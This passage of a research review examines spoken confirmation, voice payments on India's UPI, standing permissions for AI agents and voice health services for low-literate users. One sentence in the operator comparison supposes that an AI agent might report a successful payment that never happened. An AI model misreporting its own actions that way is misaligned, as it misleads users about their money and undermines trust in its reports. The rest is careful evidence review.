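The IVR interview took 14 minutes 12 seconds on average, compared with about 6 minutes for the operator. The slow recorded prompts alone lasted more than 12 minutes. Chakraborty and colleagues did not measure how much time confirmation took.

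### Asking the question well

#### Keys or speech

No experiment compared a spoken "yes" with a key press for the same confirmation. Callers are unlikely to press a key just to be polite, but switching between keys and speech confuses them. Farmers in Gujarat who had been pressing keys struggled when they had to record a spoken question. *Real-time Automated Surveys among Low-literate Masses using Voice-based Telephone Services* (Raza, Razaq and colleagues, 2016) describes similar confusion in a study of 150 rural teachers in Uganda, who also disliked taking the phone away from their ear to press a button.

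A bank that wants a key press before it sends money should therefore explain the key press at the start of the call and wait long enough for the caller to lower the phone, press the key and listen again.

#### One value at a time

Each confirmation in the drivers' interview covered a single answer, so the good results for numbers are evidence only for that format. Nobody has shown that callers catch as many errors when a read-back contains several values. Medhi and colleagues found a related problem with text receipts in interviews with 90 people in four countries. Almost everyone could identify and explain the numbers, but people had difficulty with receipts that covered more than one transaction.

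When a system confirms only some answers, callers may mistake a new question for a confirmation. In a pilot of the drivers' interview, one man assumed that a confirmation followed every question, so he pressed 1 after each answer and answered some of the next questions without hearing them. The team added the words "next question" before each new item and stopped callers from interrupting them. An agent that confirms only risky actions has the same problem, and needs to make the start of a payment check just as obvious.

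#### Menu length

Designers of these systems kept menus short. The Gujarat service offered two or three options at a time, and Artha Global's *CRI Methodology Note* (2023), on phone surveys in India, describes a maximum of four. The drivers made no errors on multiple-choice questions with three or four options. None of the experiments tested longer lists directly, so a maximum of four is sensible but unproven.

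Nested menus are harder to use than single-level ones. Of the 90 people that Medhi and colleagues interviewed, 56 couldn't at first navigate the layered menus on a phone. The farmers in Gujarat had the most trouble sorting their question into a category, which took several menu levels. A voice agent can avoid menus by asking what the caller wants, but if the caller says a common name such as Halima and the agent lists nine matching contacts, the caller has to use a menu again.

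#### Repetition

Six drivers dropped out because of difficulties with the interface. Five of them apparently could not understand or answer a question and hung up after hearing it several times. Two of those five calls had background noise.

Repeating a question helps a caller who didn't hear it, but not one who heard it and didn't understand. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest explaining the question differently or offering help when a caller goes silent. The farming service instead went through the options one by one as yes/no questions. Any of these is better than a third identical prompt, although no one has compared them.

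#### What each answer means

The drivers' multiple-choice questions gave each key together with its meaning, in a form such as "if you are married, press 1". For yes/no questions, the drivers first heard a question such as "Are you married?" and then an explanation of which key meant yes. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that this difference in wording is why multiple choice produced no errors in 100 answers, while yes/no produced seven in 220. The evidence is weak, because if both kinds of question were equally error-prone, all seven errors would fall among the yes/no answers about 7% of the time.

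For a payment, the equivalent would be "To send fifteen hundred to Halima, say 'send'. To stop, say 'stop'." A polite "yes" is then no longer a valid answer, but the prompt depends on callers using the words they have just heard. Designers of English-language systems often put a word in the prompt so that the caller will echo it, or end a question in a way that limits the possible answers. *What Will People Say?* (Precoda and Podesva, 2003) tested whether this works with speakers of Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, and found that the system's wording influenced them much less than it influenced American English speakers.

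That study was about language and culture, not literacy, but it means an agent can't assume callers will say "send" because the agent did. The agent should accept other clear ways of agreeing, and if the caller only says "yes", it should ask how much to send.

The drivers had the opposite problem with examples. Even after the team gave several examples of how to enter a number, one man kept typing in the example numbers as his own answers. An agent that asks "How much? For example, five hundred" may get "five hundred" as the answer, so it is safer to leave plausible amounts out of the question.

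#### When "no" is wrong

A "no" answer can also be unreliable, though consent trials mostly focus on false "yes" answers. In six of the seven yes/no errors, the driver pressed "no" but meant "yes". Raza and colleagues saw this on a larger scale when they sent automated calls to about 67,000 people on lists of vocational trainees in Pakistan. Human operators later called back some of the people who had answered. The operators confirmed 56 of 61 "yes" answers about having received training, but only 21 of 60 "no" answers.

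The recorded question was whether "you or someone you know" had recently completed training, and callers were told to press 1 if this was true and 2 otherwise. A 2 could therefore mean anything from "no" to "I don't understand". Of the 39 people whose "no" turned out to be wrong, nine said they hadn't understood the instructions. Five thought someone else might have answered the phone. Another five had done the training but thought it was worthless, and had apparently answered "no" for that reason.

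A mistaken "no" to a payment usually does little harm, but one to an enrolment could leave a mother without a service she wanted. The agent should therefore ask what is wrong before it ends the call.

#### Asking for something the caller knows

A confirmation can also fail because the caller doesn't know the right answer. Vashistha and Thies (2013), in *How Should Users Convey Their Location to an Interactive Voice Response System?*, asked 71 low-income callers in India to give their location in three ways. A human transcribed the recordings, so the results contain no speech recognition errors. Only 55% gave the correct postal code and 72% the correct telephone area code. Seven people gave their area code when asked for the postal code.

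Reading these codes back would have caught few of the mistakes, since many callers presumably thought the codes they had given were right. Reading back the name of a village or landmark would be a better check. Similarly, in payments, a caller may recognise a recording of Halima's voice but not the digits of her account.

### How far the results apply to current agents

Some of these findings are about technology that voice agents have replaced. Callers no longer have to know that the command is "question", and an agent can explain "account summary" in simpler words if they sound confused. The completion rates from 2009 and 2011 are therefore a poor guide to how many people could use a good voice agent today.

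Because people helped the callers in these studies, the results could overstate or understate how well callers would do with an agent alone. Callers who finished the Bangalore voice task needed four prompts on average from a person who could see them. An agent could give some of that help, but it can't see when a caller looks confused, and a caller alone at home has no one else to ask. The drivers also had a live introduction, which explained what an IVR was and warned them that nobody would answer questions. Chakraborty and colleagues believe this kept many of them on the line but did not test it.

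The operator experiment is only a partial guide to how low-literate callers would fare with an AI agent. An operator can answer questions and adapt, like an AI agent, but doesn't report a successful payment that never happened, as an AI agent might. The callers in that experiment could also read and had practised.

The 20 drivers in the confirmation study were unrepresentative in other ways. All were men, 17 had used an IVR before, and eight had more than ten years of education. The figures also leave out people who hung up in confusion. The 37% false-yes rate may well understate the rate among first-time callers who can't read.

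This still needs to be measured as the technology improves. The drivers approved wrong numbers that the system had stored exactly as they typed them, so a more accurate recogniser would not have helped. A fluent agent might do better because it can rephrase the question, or worse if callers trust it more and listen less carefully.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by having an agent read back a wrong amount on some practice calls, with no real money at stake, and counting how many callers agree. They would need about 360 wrong read-backs to measure a rate near 37% to within five percentage points, and more if the same callers account for many of the errors. They could then compare "Is that right?" with "How much should Halima get?", a comparison none of these experiments made.

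## Field evidence from voice banking and payments

In India, people with a bank account and a basic phone can pay each other by calling a number. The calls use the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a network that moves money between bank accounts almost instantly. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs it, and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, oversees it. About 555 million people had joined UPI by June 2026 (News On AIR, *Nearly 55.5 Crore Users Onboarded on UPI as of June*, 2026). In August 2026, UPI handled 24.51 billion payments worth ₹29.82 trillion, an average of about ₹1,200 ($13) each (Ojha, *UPI on a feature phone*, 2026).

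UPI 123PAY, which began in March 2022, works on basic phones without internet. Hello! UPI followed in September 2023 and lets people give spoken commands in an app or on a 123PAY call. NPCI's *The Future of Inclusive Payments*, from about 2022, predicted that almost 10% of payments would be made by voice within five years. At August's volume, that would be about 2.5 billion voice payments a month.

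The official totals don't separate voice from the rest, so they can't show how good that forecast was, but NPCI should be able to work it out. TaxGuru's *Hello! UPI* reproduces the October 2023 rules, under which every payment must carry one tag for the channel and another for the language. By matching complaints to those tags, NPCI could check whether people who pay by phone call in Telugu, for example, lose more money than people who tap a screen.

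### A payment by phone, step by step

Deccan Herald's *How to make UPI payments on featured phones without internet* describes a transfer to another person. The caller dials the service, chooses a language and presses 1 to send money. They say the name of their bank and press 1 again to confirm the details. They then enter the recipient's mobile number and confirm again. Finally, they give the amount and their PIN.

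The guide lists no step for confirming the amount before the caller enters the PIN. A caller who types 1,000 instead of 100 would get no warning of the mistake, unless the real call repeats the amount when it asks for the PIN. Leaving out a read-back here is a bad choice, because confirmation caught most of the wrong numbers in the experiment with Indian drivers.

Bill and shop payments work differently. Bharat Connect's *UPI 123Pay* explains how to pay a bill, and NPCI's *Product Booklet* and web page *UPI 123PAY* describe two ways to pay a shop.

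| Payment | Who names the payee | Who supplies the amount | Listed check before the PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a person | Caller enters a mobile number | Caller | "Details" after the number, before the amount |
| Bill | Caller says the company's name | The company's records | Caller's name, amount and company |
| Shop, by missed call | Shop | Shop | None |
| Shop, by tapping a soundbox | The tap identifies the shop | Caller | None |

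Bill payment has the best check because the caller hears the name on the account. If they enter the wrong customer number, they will probably hear someone else's name. The amount comes from the company's own records, so neither the caller nor a speech recogniser can introduce an error. Transfers between people would also be safer if the caller heard the recipient's name, because a name is much easier to check by ear than a ten-digit phone number.

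In the missed-call method, the shop enters the customer's phone number and the bill. The customer rings a number and hangs up, then gets a call asking for their PIN. This is easy to use, but it teaches people that a phone call asking for a PIN is normal, which a fraudster could exploit. The genuine calls come from one fixed number, but it has 11 digits, and many low-literacy users can reliably read only three.

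ThePrint's *'Mujhe EMI bharna hai'* describes a more conversational phone line built with Bhashini, the Indian government's translation service. The line asks in Hindi, English or Telugu for the recipient's number and the amount, and the bank calls back to confirm. The call-back gives the caller a second chance to catch a mistake, as long as the bank says the amount it is about to send. Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, says banks are adopting the technology slowly because anything that moves money needs more testing.

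In its rules, NPCI tells companies to "ensure accuracy and customer choice" before acting on a spoken request, but doesn't specify which values to read back or how many errors are acceptable. The booklet requires a fallback for when the system fails to capture the caller's voice, but not for when it transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen" and carries on.

### Where the PIN goes

NPCI requires users to enter their PIN by hand, even when the rest of the payment is spoken. On a call, they type it on the phone's keypad, so nobody nearby can overhear it. But a correct PIN is mainly evidence that the caller is allowed to use the account, since a caller who misheard the amount would still enter the same PIN.

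Because callers lower the phone to type, the service should read back the amount and payee, then pause before asking for the PIN.

*'Hello UPI'*, a guide from Paytm, one of India's big payment companies, tells users to give the PIN "through your voice". The guide may be wrong about how the product works, but a reader who follows it could say their PIN aloud in a shop where everyone can hear it.

Setting the PIN is harder than using it. According to Punjab National Bank's *UPI 123PAY*, a caller must give the last six digits of their debit card, its expiry date, the cash-machine PIN and a one-time code from the bank. A caller who can't find the expiry date or open a text message needs help while choosing the new PIN, and the helper may well learn it.

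### Helpers

People relied on helpers long before voice agents. In *Mobile-Banking Adoption and Usage*, Medhi, Ratan and Toyama used the 90 interviews described earlier to study five services in India, Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa in the late 2000s. Three of the eight people in the study who used M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, never made a payment themselves. They gave their cash, and sometimes their phone, to a friend or a local agent. Of 27 people who used phones only for calls, 24 couldn't type a single word.

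Seven of the 30 Filipinos and six of the 23 South Africans feared that a transfer might not arrive and doubted that anyone could trace it. Eight of the 34 people in Kenya and South Africa said that money sent with friends or relatives sometimes never arrived. M-PESA appealed to people partly because it confirmed each transfer.

Medhi and colleagues recruited some participants through the banking companies, and the groups were small, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how many people depend on helpers today. They are still a reason for a service not to assume that the account holder is the one holding the phone.

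NPCI's booklet tells companies to prevent conference calls during a payment. This stops a stranger from listening in or coaching the caller over the same line, but it also stops a trusted son in another city from joining. It doesn't stop a helper standing next to the caller from hearing the call on loudspeaker and watching the caller enter the PIN.

### After a mistake

A caller who pays the wrong person has to notice the mistake before they can do anything about it. When a caller pays a bill, the system confirms the payment on the call and by text message, but a caller who can't read needs someone else to read the text. Punjab National Bank's phone line also plays the history of past payments, which is a better option for these callers. They could use it to check a transfer the next day without showing anyone their messages.

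Callers then have to complain. The Hello! UPI rules allow voice services to help with complaints, which could spare callers a written form. NPCI's booklet says companies should have a "proper dispute management process", but it sets no deadline and promises no refund. Speed is important because the recipient gets the money almost at once and may spend it before the sender finds out.

Fraud controls can protect people without asking them to read or remember anything. The Hello! UPI rules allow spoken alerts about suspicious payments. In September 2026, the RBI was piloting a platform with eight banks for sharing fraud information in real time, according to *RBI Speeds Up IDPIC Rollout To Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (Rao, 2026). If the bank already suspects the recipient's account, it can hold the payment instead of relying on a frightened caller to say no.

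### Soundboxes

A soundbox is a small speaker on a shop counter that announces incoming payments, so the shopkeeper doesn't have to read a phone or trust what a customer's screen shows.

Customers with basic phones can also use it. They call a number, touch their phone to the box, press the # key after a tone, and enter the amount and their PIN. The box then announces whether the payment succeeded, and the customer hears the same result on the call.

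The box's announcement comes too late to prevent a mistake, but buyer and seller hear it together. If the box stays silent, both know that something has gone wrong. If it also speaks the amount, a customer who has paid ₹500 for ₹50 of vegetables can ask for the difference in cash on the spot. In terms of the action threshold, the box reduces the cost of an error.

Someone sending money to a sister in another city has no such witness. A service could approximate one by calling the sister and telling her the amount while the sender is still on the line, but none of the services described here does this.

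Other people nearby also hear the soundbox, which is fine when someone buys vegetables but less so when they pay at a clinic. The problem would grow if soundboxes did more. Business Today's *Can the soundbox become a bank branch?* (2026) reports that ToneTag, a Bengaluru company, thinks they could offer banking services.

### Ujjivan's talking app

Ujjivan Small Finance Bank lends mainly to groups of women, many of whom sew, cook or clean for a living. The bank first assumed that an app with text in regional languages would suit them, but Diptarag Deb, a senior vice president, told ThePrint that this was wrong. When the bank's team asked people how they used their phones, it found that customers sent voice notes and hardly typed.

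The bank launched Hello Ujjivan in 2022 with Navana.ai, a Mumbai company that makes speech recognition for Indian languages. Hello Ujjivan's icons are based on things customers already know. The one for loan statements is yellow, like the bank's paper statements, and the one for a fixed deposit shows a hand putting a ₹100 note in a clay pot. Each icon has a button that plays a spoken explanation in one of nine languages.

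A newer voice bot lets customers say what they want. When Sandeep, a 41-year-old pantry worker, said "Mujhe EMI bharna hai" ("I want to pay my loan instalment"), it opened the payment page. He also has a State Bank of India account, but said he couldn't understand that bank's app well even in Hindi. Because the bot only opens the page, a user it mishears loses a few seconds but no money. It can therefore safely act without asking for confirmation, unlike a bot that paid the instalment itself.

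ThePrint reports that customers now log in once or twice a month, up from once every six months. This appears to be the bank's own figure, and it counts logins, not correct payments. Customers might log in more often because they are confused. Navana.ai's bot for another lender, Bajaj Finserv, reportedly closes ₹1.5 billion of personal loans a month in six languages, but this figure does not show whether borrowers understood the interest rate. An independent evaluation would have to test that and compare payment errors with and without the bot.

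In the families of both customers in the article, the wife took out the loan and the husband used the app. One of the husbands had finished tenth grade, so he is hardly typical of people who can't read. The arrangement may suit both couples, but it means the bank could record an active, satisfied user when the borrower has never heard the terms from the app.

### From approving each payment to standing permission

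All the UPI calls described so far end with a PIN. NPCI also lets account holders give a standing permission and skip the PIN for later payments. NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) introduced UPI Circle, which lets an account holder share payment rights with up to five people. Under partial delegation, a daughter can start a payment from her mother's account, but her mother has to enter her own PIN to approve it. Under full delegation, the daughter can pay on her own up to a limit.

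Full delegation is a clear improvement for a mother who already shares her PIN with her daughter, because the daughter can still buy groceries but can't empty the account. However, the setup is difficult for a mother who can't read. FintechBizNews' *BHIM Goes Live With UPI Circle Full Delegation* lists the steps in BHIM, NPCI's payment app. The mother has to choose her relationship to her daughter, verify her daughter's identity, and set a monthly limit and an end date, all on a screen. If she can't read, she will probably ask her daughter to do it, which would let the daughter set her own spending limit.

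In October 2025, NPCI extended UPI Circle to devices and software, which opened it to AI agents. *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025), a summary by the law firm Khaitan & Co, says the account holder's app must clearly display the software before the user authorises it, which is little use to someone who can't read the display.

A second tool, Reserve Pay, sets money aside in the customer's account so that a merchant can take it in several payments. The limits are:

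| Permission | Maximum amount | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| UPI Circle, for a person | ₹15,000 a month and ₹5,000 per payment | Five years in BHIM |
| UPI Circle, for a device or software | ₹15,000 a month and ₹5,000 per payment | Not given |
| Reserve Pay, for one merchant | ₹10,000 in total | 90 days |

New UPI Circle permissions also have a 24-hour cooling period, during which spending on a device or software can't exceed ₹5,000. This gives a user who agreed in a hurry some time to reconsider, but only if they know they agreed to something.

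These limits are high for the people voice banking is supposed to reach. Nag said Bhashini's designers had in mind a villager earning ₹100–200 a day. The national limit of ₹15,000 is 75 to 150 days' pay at that wage, so it would do almost nothing to protect this user, who would need to choose a much lower limit.

Cancelling can also be difficult. *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs*, from the payment company Pine Labs, says customers won't find an option to revoke Reserve Pay in their UPI app. But *NPCI Circulars*, javajack's online summary of the rules, says customers can still revoke it. These could both be true if customers have to cancel somewhere else. Even so, a permission that is easy to give in the app but impossible to cancel there doesn't suit people who struggle with menus.

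In February 2026, the RBI asked NPCI to examine a rise in complaints about AutoPay, UPI's older system for recurring payments, according to Angel One's *RBI Asks NPCI To Review Rise in UPI Autopay Debit Complaints* (2026). Users complained about incorrect deductions and payments that were hard to cancel. These complaints came from UPI users in general. People who can't read a bank statement would presumably have more trouble noticing an incorrect deduction, so complaint figures could understate the harm to them.

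### The Unified Agent Protocol

On 1 September 2026, Reuters cited three unnamed sources as saying that India was preparing to let AI agents make small UPI payments without approval for each one (republished in Deccan Chronicle as *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, 2026). The sources expected NPCI to unveil the system, the Unified Agent Protocol, at a conference in Mumbai the following week.

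UPI's AI protocol was due to launch on 10 September, but late the night before, NPCI told the industry that the launch was on hold until the RBI approved it. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) attributes this to five people who knew of the decision. NPCI expected to spend a few months working on user protection and on who is liable when an agent goes wrong, then ask for approval again. The protocol does not seem to have launched by early December.

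The design is therefore provisional. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) summarises Reuters reporting that the protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay and let users set rules for when an agent may pay and how much. It would also include spending limits, identity checks and an audit trail. Banks currently cap Reserve Pay at ₹10,000 for 90 days, but NPCI could change both limits for agents.

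NPCI also plans liability rules, but the sources did not describe them. Under UPI Circle, liability stays with the account holder, according to Bar and Bench's *UPI on Internet of Things*. If NPCI kept that rule for agents, a customer could pay for an agent's mistake, and the company behind the agent would have little financial reason to check before making a payment.

An audit trail could help settle such disputes, especially when the agent's spoken account differs from what it did. But a customer with no written receipt needs someone to play or explain the record, preferably someone who doesn't work for the company that made the mistake.

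Neither Business Standard nor Apetrei mentions any provision for voice or for people who can't read. That may change, since NPCI wants to reach them. *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI* (Stan, 2026) reports that NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, has said AI could help bring in the next half billion users, partly by signing them up by voice in many languages.

In June 2026, Pine Labs launched P3P, which lets an agent choose a product, negotiate and pay after a single authorisation. ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) quotes the company's description: "No human authentication. No interruption. No friction." The first live use was an app whose agents buy digital gold when it reaches a price set by the user. This is very different from a villager sending money home, and the announcement is promotional and doesn't show that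 customers understand what they have authorised.

### Are fewer questions better?

There is a good case for standing permission. The phone transfer described earlier takes nine steps, so someone who sends money home every week must complete them 52 times a year. Some people will give up, and others will hand the phone and PIN to a helper. An agent that can pay only one grocer, up to ₹300 a week, looks fairly safe compared with a helper who has unlimited access. *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) argues that elderly people in particular could benefit from having routine purchases handled for them.

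A standing permission is harder to understand than a payment. A caller needs to know the price and the shop to approve ₹300 for rice, but to approve a permission they also need to know how often the agent can pay, when the permission ends, how to cancel it and what happens if the agent buys the wrong thing. If they approve a weekly limit of ₹300 but think it is a single payment, the agent could spend ₹15,600 of their money in a year without breaking its rules.

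In December 2026, RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. asked whether a customer who tells an AI assistant to analyse their spending has also authorised it to buy something. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reports that he wants banks to enforce the limits of an agent's authority and give customers effective ways to monitor, restrict or revoke it.

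For someone who can't read, those ways have to work by voice. NPCI and the banks already have most of the parts, including phone lines that play past payments and systems that call customers back. A bank could start with a one-month permission for a single shop, call the customer after each payment to say how much the agent spent, and let them cancel the permission on the call by saying "stop". It could then renew the permission only for customers who can say what it allows.

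## Field evidence from health lines and enrolment calls

India's health ministry runs Kilkari, the world's largest phone programme for mothers. It makes one recorded call a week from the second trimester of pregnancy until the child turns one, up to 72 calls of about 77 seconds each. Its developers had to decide how to get permission from women who can't read a form, and their call records show how much of a spoken message people hear. Unlike an AI agent, a recording can't mishear anyone or invent advice.

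### Joining and leaving Kilkari

BBC Media Action, the charity that designed Kilkari, first tested it in the state of Bihar in 2013. The telecom regulator required women to call a free number and press keys to confirm twice. *Ten lessons learnt* (Chamberlain, Dutt and colleagues, 2021) reports that this shut out many women who could not make outgoing calls or follow the prompts. The project then had a call centre ask for consent, which was just as hard because rural women who had never heard of the internet or data struggled with the idea of "informed consent".

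When the ministry took Kilkari national, it got an exemption from the regulator's consent rules and enrolled women automatically from government registers of pregnancies and births. The reasoning was that free health information mattered more than data protection concerns. Health workers were supposed to tell women to expect the calls. In some places they didn't, and some families hung up, thinking the calls were spam.

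Skipping consent is easier to defend for a recording that gives general advice than for an agent that asks a woman whether she is pregnant and stores the answer.

As a safeguard, Kilkari lets listeners unsubscribe at the end of every call, but most answered calls end before that option comes up. *Assessing exposure to Kilkari* (Bashingwa, Mohan and colleagues, 2021) reports that listeners stayed for at least three-quarters of the message in only 43% of answered calls. On a shared phone, whoever is still listening at the end can also unsubscribe a woman who wants the calls.

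At the time of the study, the programme itself also dropped anyone who heard less than a quarter of every call for six weeks, because the system did not have room for all the subscribers. If a woman's brother-in-law keeps hanging up on the calls, she could lose the service without ever knowing she had it.

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that works on Kilkari, now gives women voice calls by default but requires them to opt in to WhatsApp messages, according to its *Q3 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026).

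### How much people hear

In 2018, Kilkari made 1.2 to 1.4 million call attempts a day, and people answered 17% of them. The system tries each message up to nine times, so someone eventually answered 75% of scheduled messages. Of the answered calls, 48% lasted for at least half the message, which is enough to hear the topic and the advice. Someone therefore heard the main point of about 36% of scheduled messages (75% × 48%).

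The person who answered a Kilkari call may not have been the mother. Chamberlain and colleagues warn that the phone numbers listed for women in government databases probably belong to male relatives. Many calls also came too late, mainly because of slow data entry, and 58% of subscribers first answered after the birth. *Learning to Call* (2025) reports that Kilkari fails to reach about 23% of women, even after repeated attempts.

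People can also hear a whole message without understanding it. In user tests across five Hindi-speaking states, rural women understood Hindi much less well than men did, largely because they rarely left home and had less access to radio and television. Kilkari's designers chose the simplest Hindi that most women could follow. They also found in Bihar that people understood and remembered more when a call gave only one instruction, but the national version had to fit several instructions into each call. An agent does not have Kilkari's limit on the number of calls it can tailor, so it could give one instruction at a time.

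### What the trials found

LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, randomly assigned 5,095 pregnant women in Madhya Pradesh to receive Kilkari calls or not. Just over half of the women could read a sentence. About 65% of those assigned to Kilkari heard at least half of the content in the calls they answered, but the calls had no clear effect on exclusive breastfeeding, the main outcome. Use of reversible contraception was 3.7 percentage points higher in the Kilkari group, mostly because of greater condom use. This difference was largest among the poorest women.

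All these women had agreed to the calls after a long interview at home, unlike the millions whom the ministry enrolled from a register. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to calls they never asked for.

mMitra, ARMMAN's own programme, sends recorded messages twice a week for most of pregnancy and the baby's first year. Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of an mHealth Voice Message Service (mMitra) on Infant Care*, tested it with 2,016 women in Mumbai slums, who all gave written consent. When researchers interviewed them after the birth, 17% of those who should have been getting the calls said they never had. In the group that should not have been getting any, 4% said they were. Even a signed form doesn't show that a service has reached the person who signed it.

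Babies in the mMitra group were more likely to have all their vaccinations, although this difference was partly confounded with the father's literacy. Differences in birth weight and malnutrition were not statistically significant, and mMitra mothers were less likely to have had their baby weighed recently. The analysis excluded women who said they got no calls, so it shows what the messages may do for women who receive them, which looks better than the effect of enrolling everyone.

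Many women stop listening to ARMMAN's health messages, so health workers phone some of them to explain why the messages matter. An AI system picks the women most likely to benefit from a call. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this approach with 34,453 women. Those who got a live call were 28% more likely to report taking calcium after delivery (p = 0.04). The 22% increase for iron was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

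The survey had 23 questions, so about one could pass that cut-off by chance. The researchers also compared women who had picked up the health worker's call with women who had never received one, and people who pick up may already be more engaged. They matched the two groups on the AI's own ranking, which may not remove that difference. Still, the result fits the idea that some listeners need a human's help to benefit from a recording.

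### FormBharo: an agent that fills in the form

A health worker who enrols mothers one at a time can sign up only a limited number. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a voice agent that enrols low-income, Hindi-speaking mothers by phone. ARMMAN is piloting the agent in rural Maharashtra, and its developers believe it is the first conversational voice agent to fill an enrolment form for this population.

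#### Two language models and a set of rules

A speech recogniser turns the caller's answer into text. One language model then picks out the values for the form, including any the caller volunteered early, so the agent doesn't ask for them again. Fixed rules check each value, save it and choose the next question. A second language model phrases that question in natural Hindi, and a synthetic voice reads it out slightly slower than normal.

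This is a good division of labour. The models handle free-form speech, while ordinary code controls what goes into the record and which branch of the form comes next. If the caller says she is pregnant, for example, the code selects the question about how many months, and the models cannot skip it.

If an answer is missing or breaks a rule, the agent asks again, up to a limit for each field. What happens after the last retry depends on the field:

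| After the last failed attempt | Fields |
|---|---|
| The agent ends the call | District, whether she is pregnant, month of pregnancy, child's name, child's date of birth |
| The agent skips the question | Her name, clinic, phone number linked to the clinic, WhatsApp number, last four digits of her national ID |

A caller who declines an optional question, or says she doesn't know, moves on without any retries, which is considerate and avoids pressing her into a guess. Ending the call when a required answer is missing is harsher. A woman can enrol without giving her own name but not without her child's, which a newborn may not have yet. If the recogniser fails to recognise how she says her district, she loses the enrolment over something her clinic could easily supply. It would be better to save the partial form and have a health worker call her.

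The rules catch invalid answers, such as a nine-digit phone number or a birth date in the future. But they can't catch a ten-digit number with one wrong digit, or "three months" in place of "five", because these errors look the same as correct answers.

The agent treats a turn as over after about 0.6 seconds of silence and prompts again if the caller says nothing for three seconds. Callers who have to ask a relative for a phone number will need longer.

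#### What the benchmark measured

To compare models, Dalmia and colleagues built a benchmark of 960 simulated calls. They invented five callers and worked out 48 routes through the form for each. Five women aged 18 to 35 recorded the answers four times: in good conditions, with background noise, at a different distance from the microphone, and at an unusually fast or slow pace.

With correct transcripts, most of the 11 language models filled in almost everything correctly, and two scored 100%. With transcripts from speech recognisers, the median score fell by 7.4 to 13.6 points, depending on the recogniser. One model lost 41 points with a recogniser that worked well for the other models.

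Median extraction accuracy at each turn fell by only 0.4 to 3.1 points. Dalmia and colleagues attribute the larger drop in completed forms to errors that accumulate over a call. The rules also hid some errors. With correct transcripts, one model scored 96% on single answers but 100% on finished forms, because all its errors were numbers in the wrong data format, which the rules converted.

"Form completion" here means the share of fields that are correct at the end, not the share of error-free forms. The team's chosen recogniser and extraction model got 92.5% of fields right. A caller answers 8 to 11 questions, depending on her route, so if errors were spread evenly across fields, about half of all forms would contain at least one. The true share may be lower because errors probably cluster in difficult calls. Even so, a programme that relied on these forms would send many mothers the wrong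 messages.

Results on live calls could easily be worse than on the benchmark. The benchmark recordings have twice the sampling rate of the pilot's phone line, and none combines noise with a distant microphone. The answers were scripted, so nobody gives half an answer or corrects herself midway, though Dalmia and colleagues acknowledge that real callers do both. They give no accuracy figures from the pilot.

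#### "All right" is not a read-back

In the sample calls, the agent responds to each answer with "Theek hai" ("All right") and asks the next question without repeating what it heard. The woman gives her name, her district and the month of her pregnancy, but never learns what the agent recorded.

The first language model produces this acknowledgement to make the wait feel shorter. It does so while extracting the values, before the rules have checked them. The standard for a good acknowledgement allows "got it" and similar phrases that imply understanding. A caller could therefore hear "got it" and then the same question again, or hear it after the agent has stored the wrong district, so the phrase is not evidence that the agent has understood her.

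The scoring also discourages a proper check. A separate AI judge marks down any reply that repeats or confirms the value the caller has just given, so a model that said "Three months, is that right?" would fail. A team that picked its model by this score would therefore favour models that don't read values back to the caller.

There are decent reasons to keep replies short, since reading back every answer would make the call longer and some answers are private. But Dalmia and colleagues themselves warn in their ethics statement that wrong data could delay or deny access to care, and they say that large-scale use needs ways to "confirm or correct captured information when required". The benchmark should reward confirmation and correction for the fields where a mistake matters, instead of penalising them everywhere.

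The opening of the sample call has a similar gap. The agent says that this is an automated call from a free health service and that it will ask some questions. It promises that "All the information you give will stay safe with us" and then asks for the woman's name, without asking whether she agrees. She has already contacted her local clinic to join, which suggests some consent, but she may not expect to give part of her national ID number. The agent also doesn't tell her who will see her answers or how to stop the calls. Asking whether she agrees would help, ideally with teach-back to check whether she understood.

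### Health chatbots and handing over to staff

Recorded messages can't answer the questions many women have. ARMMAN set out to build a chatbot inside Kilkari because it saw widespread demand for answers, and it quotes a woman who liked being able to ask a question "any number of times". More than 1,300 women in Mumbai use another of its chatbots, which accepts text and voice messages in Hindi and Marathi, according to ARMMAN's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-powered Chatbot Launched to Provide 24/7 Health Support to Women*.

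A few projects bring AI answers to basic phones. Viamo, which runs phone information services, piloted Ask Viamo Anything, a spoken AI line, in Zambia. Viamo's *CEO's Annual Letter* reports that women asked more questions when they had private access. The letter calls this finding independent research, but the study it draws on, *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025), says it was prepared "in close collaboration with the Viamo team".

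Viamo and the health nonprofit PATH are testing a free AI hotline in two Nigerian states, as PATH describes in *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*. The hotline's users are community health workers, who can reject a strange answer more easily than a first-time mother can, so good results wouldn't show that the line is safe for the public.

It is very hard to find figures for how often any of these services gives wrong advice, passes a caller to a nurse, or tries to and gets no answer. Usage numbers can't fill this serious gap, because a question counts as answered whether the advice was good or dangerous. Stanford's *Evidence for AI-Enabled Women's Health Care* describes a series of experiments with an Indian WhatsApp chatbot that will test, among other things, whether the option to reach a health provider makes women more likely to seek care. That test would help, but it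 wouldn't measure whether the chatbot hands women over to a provider when it should.

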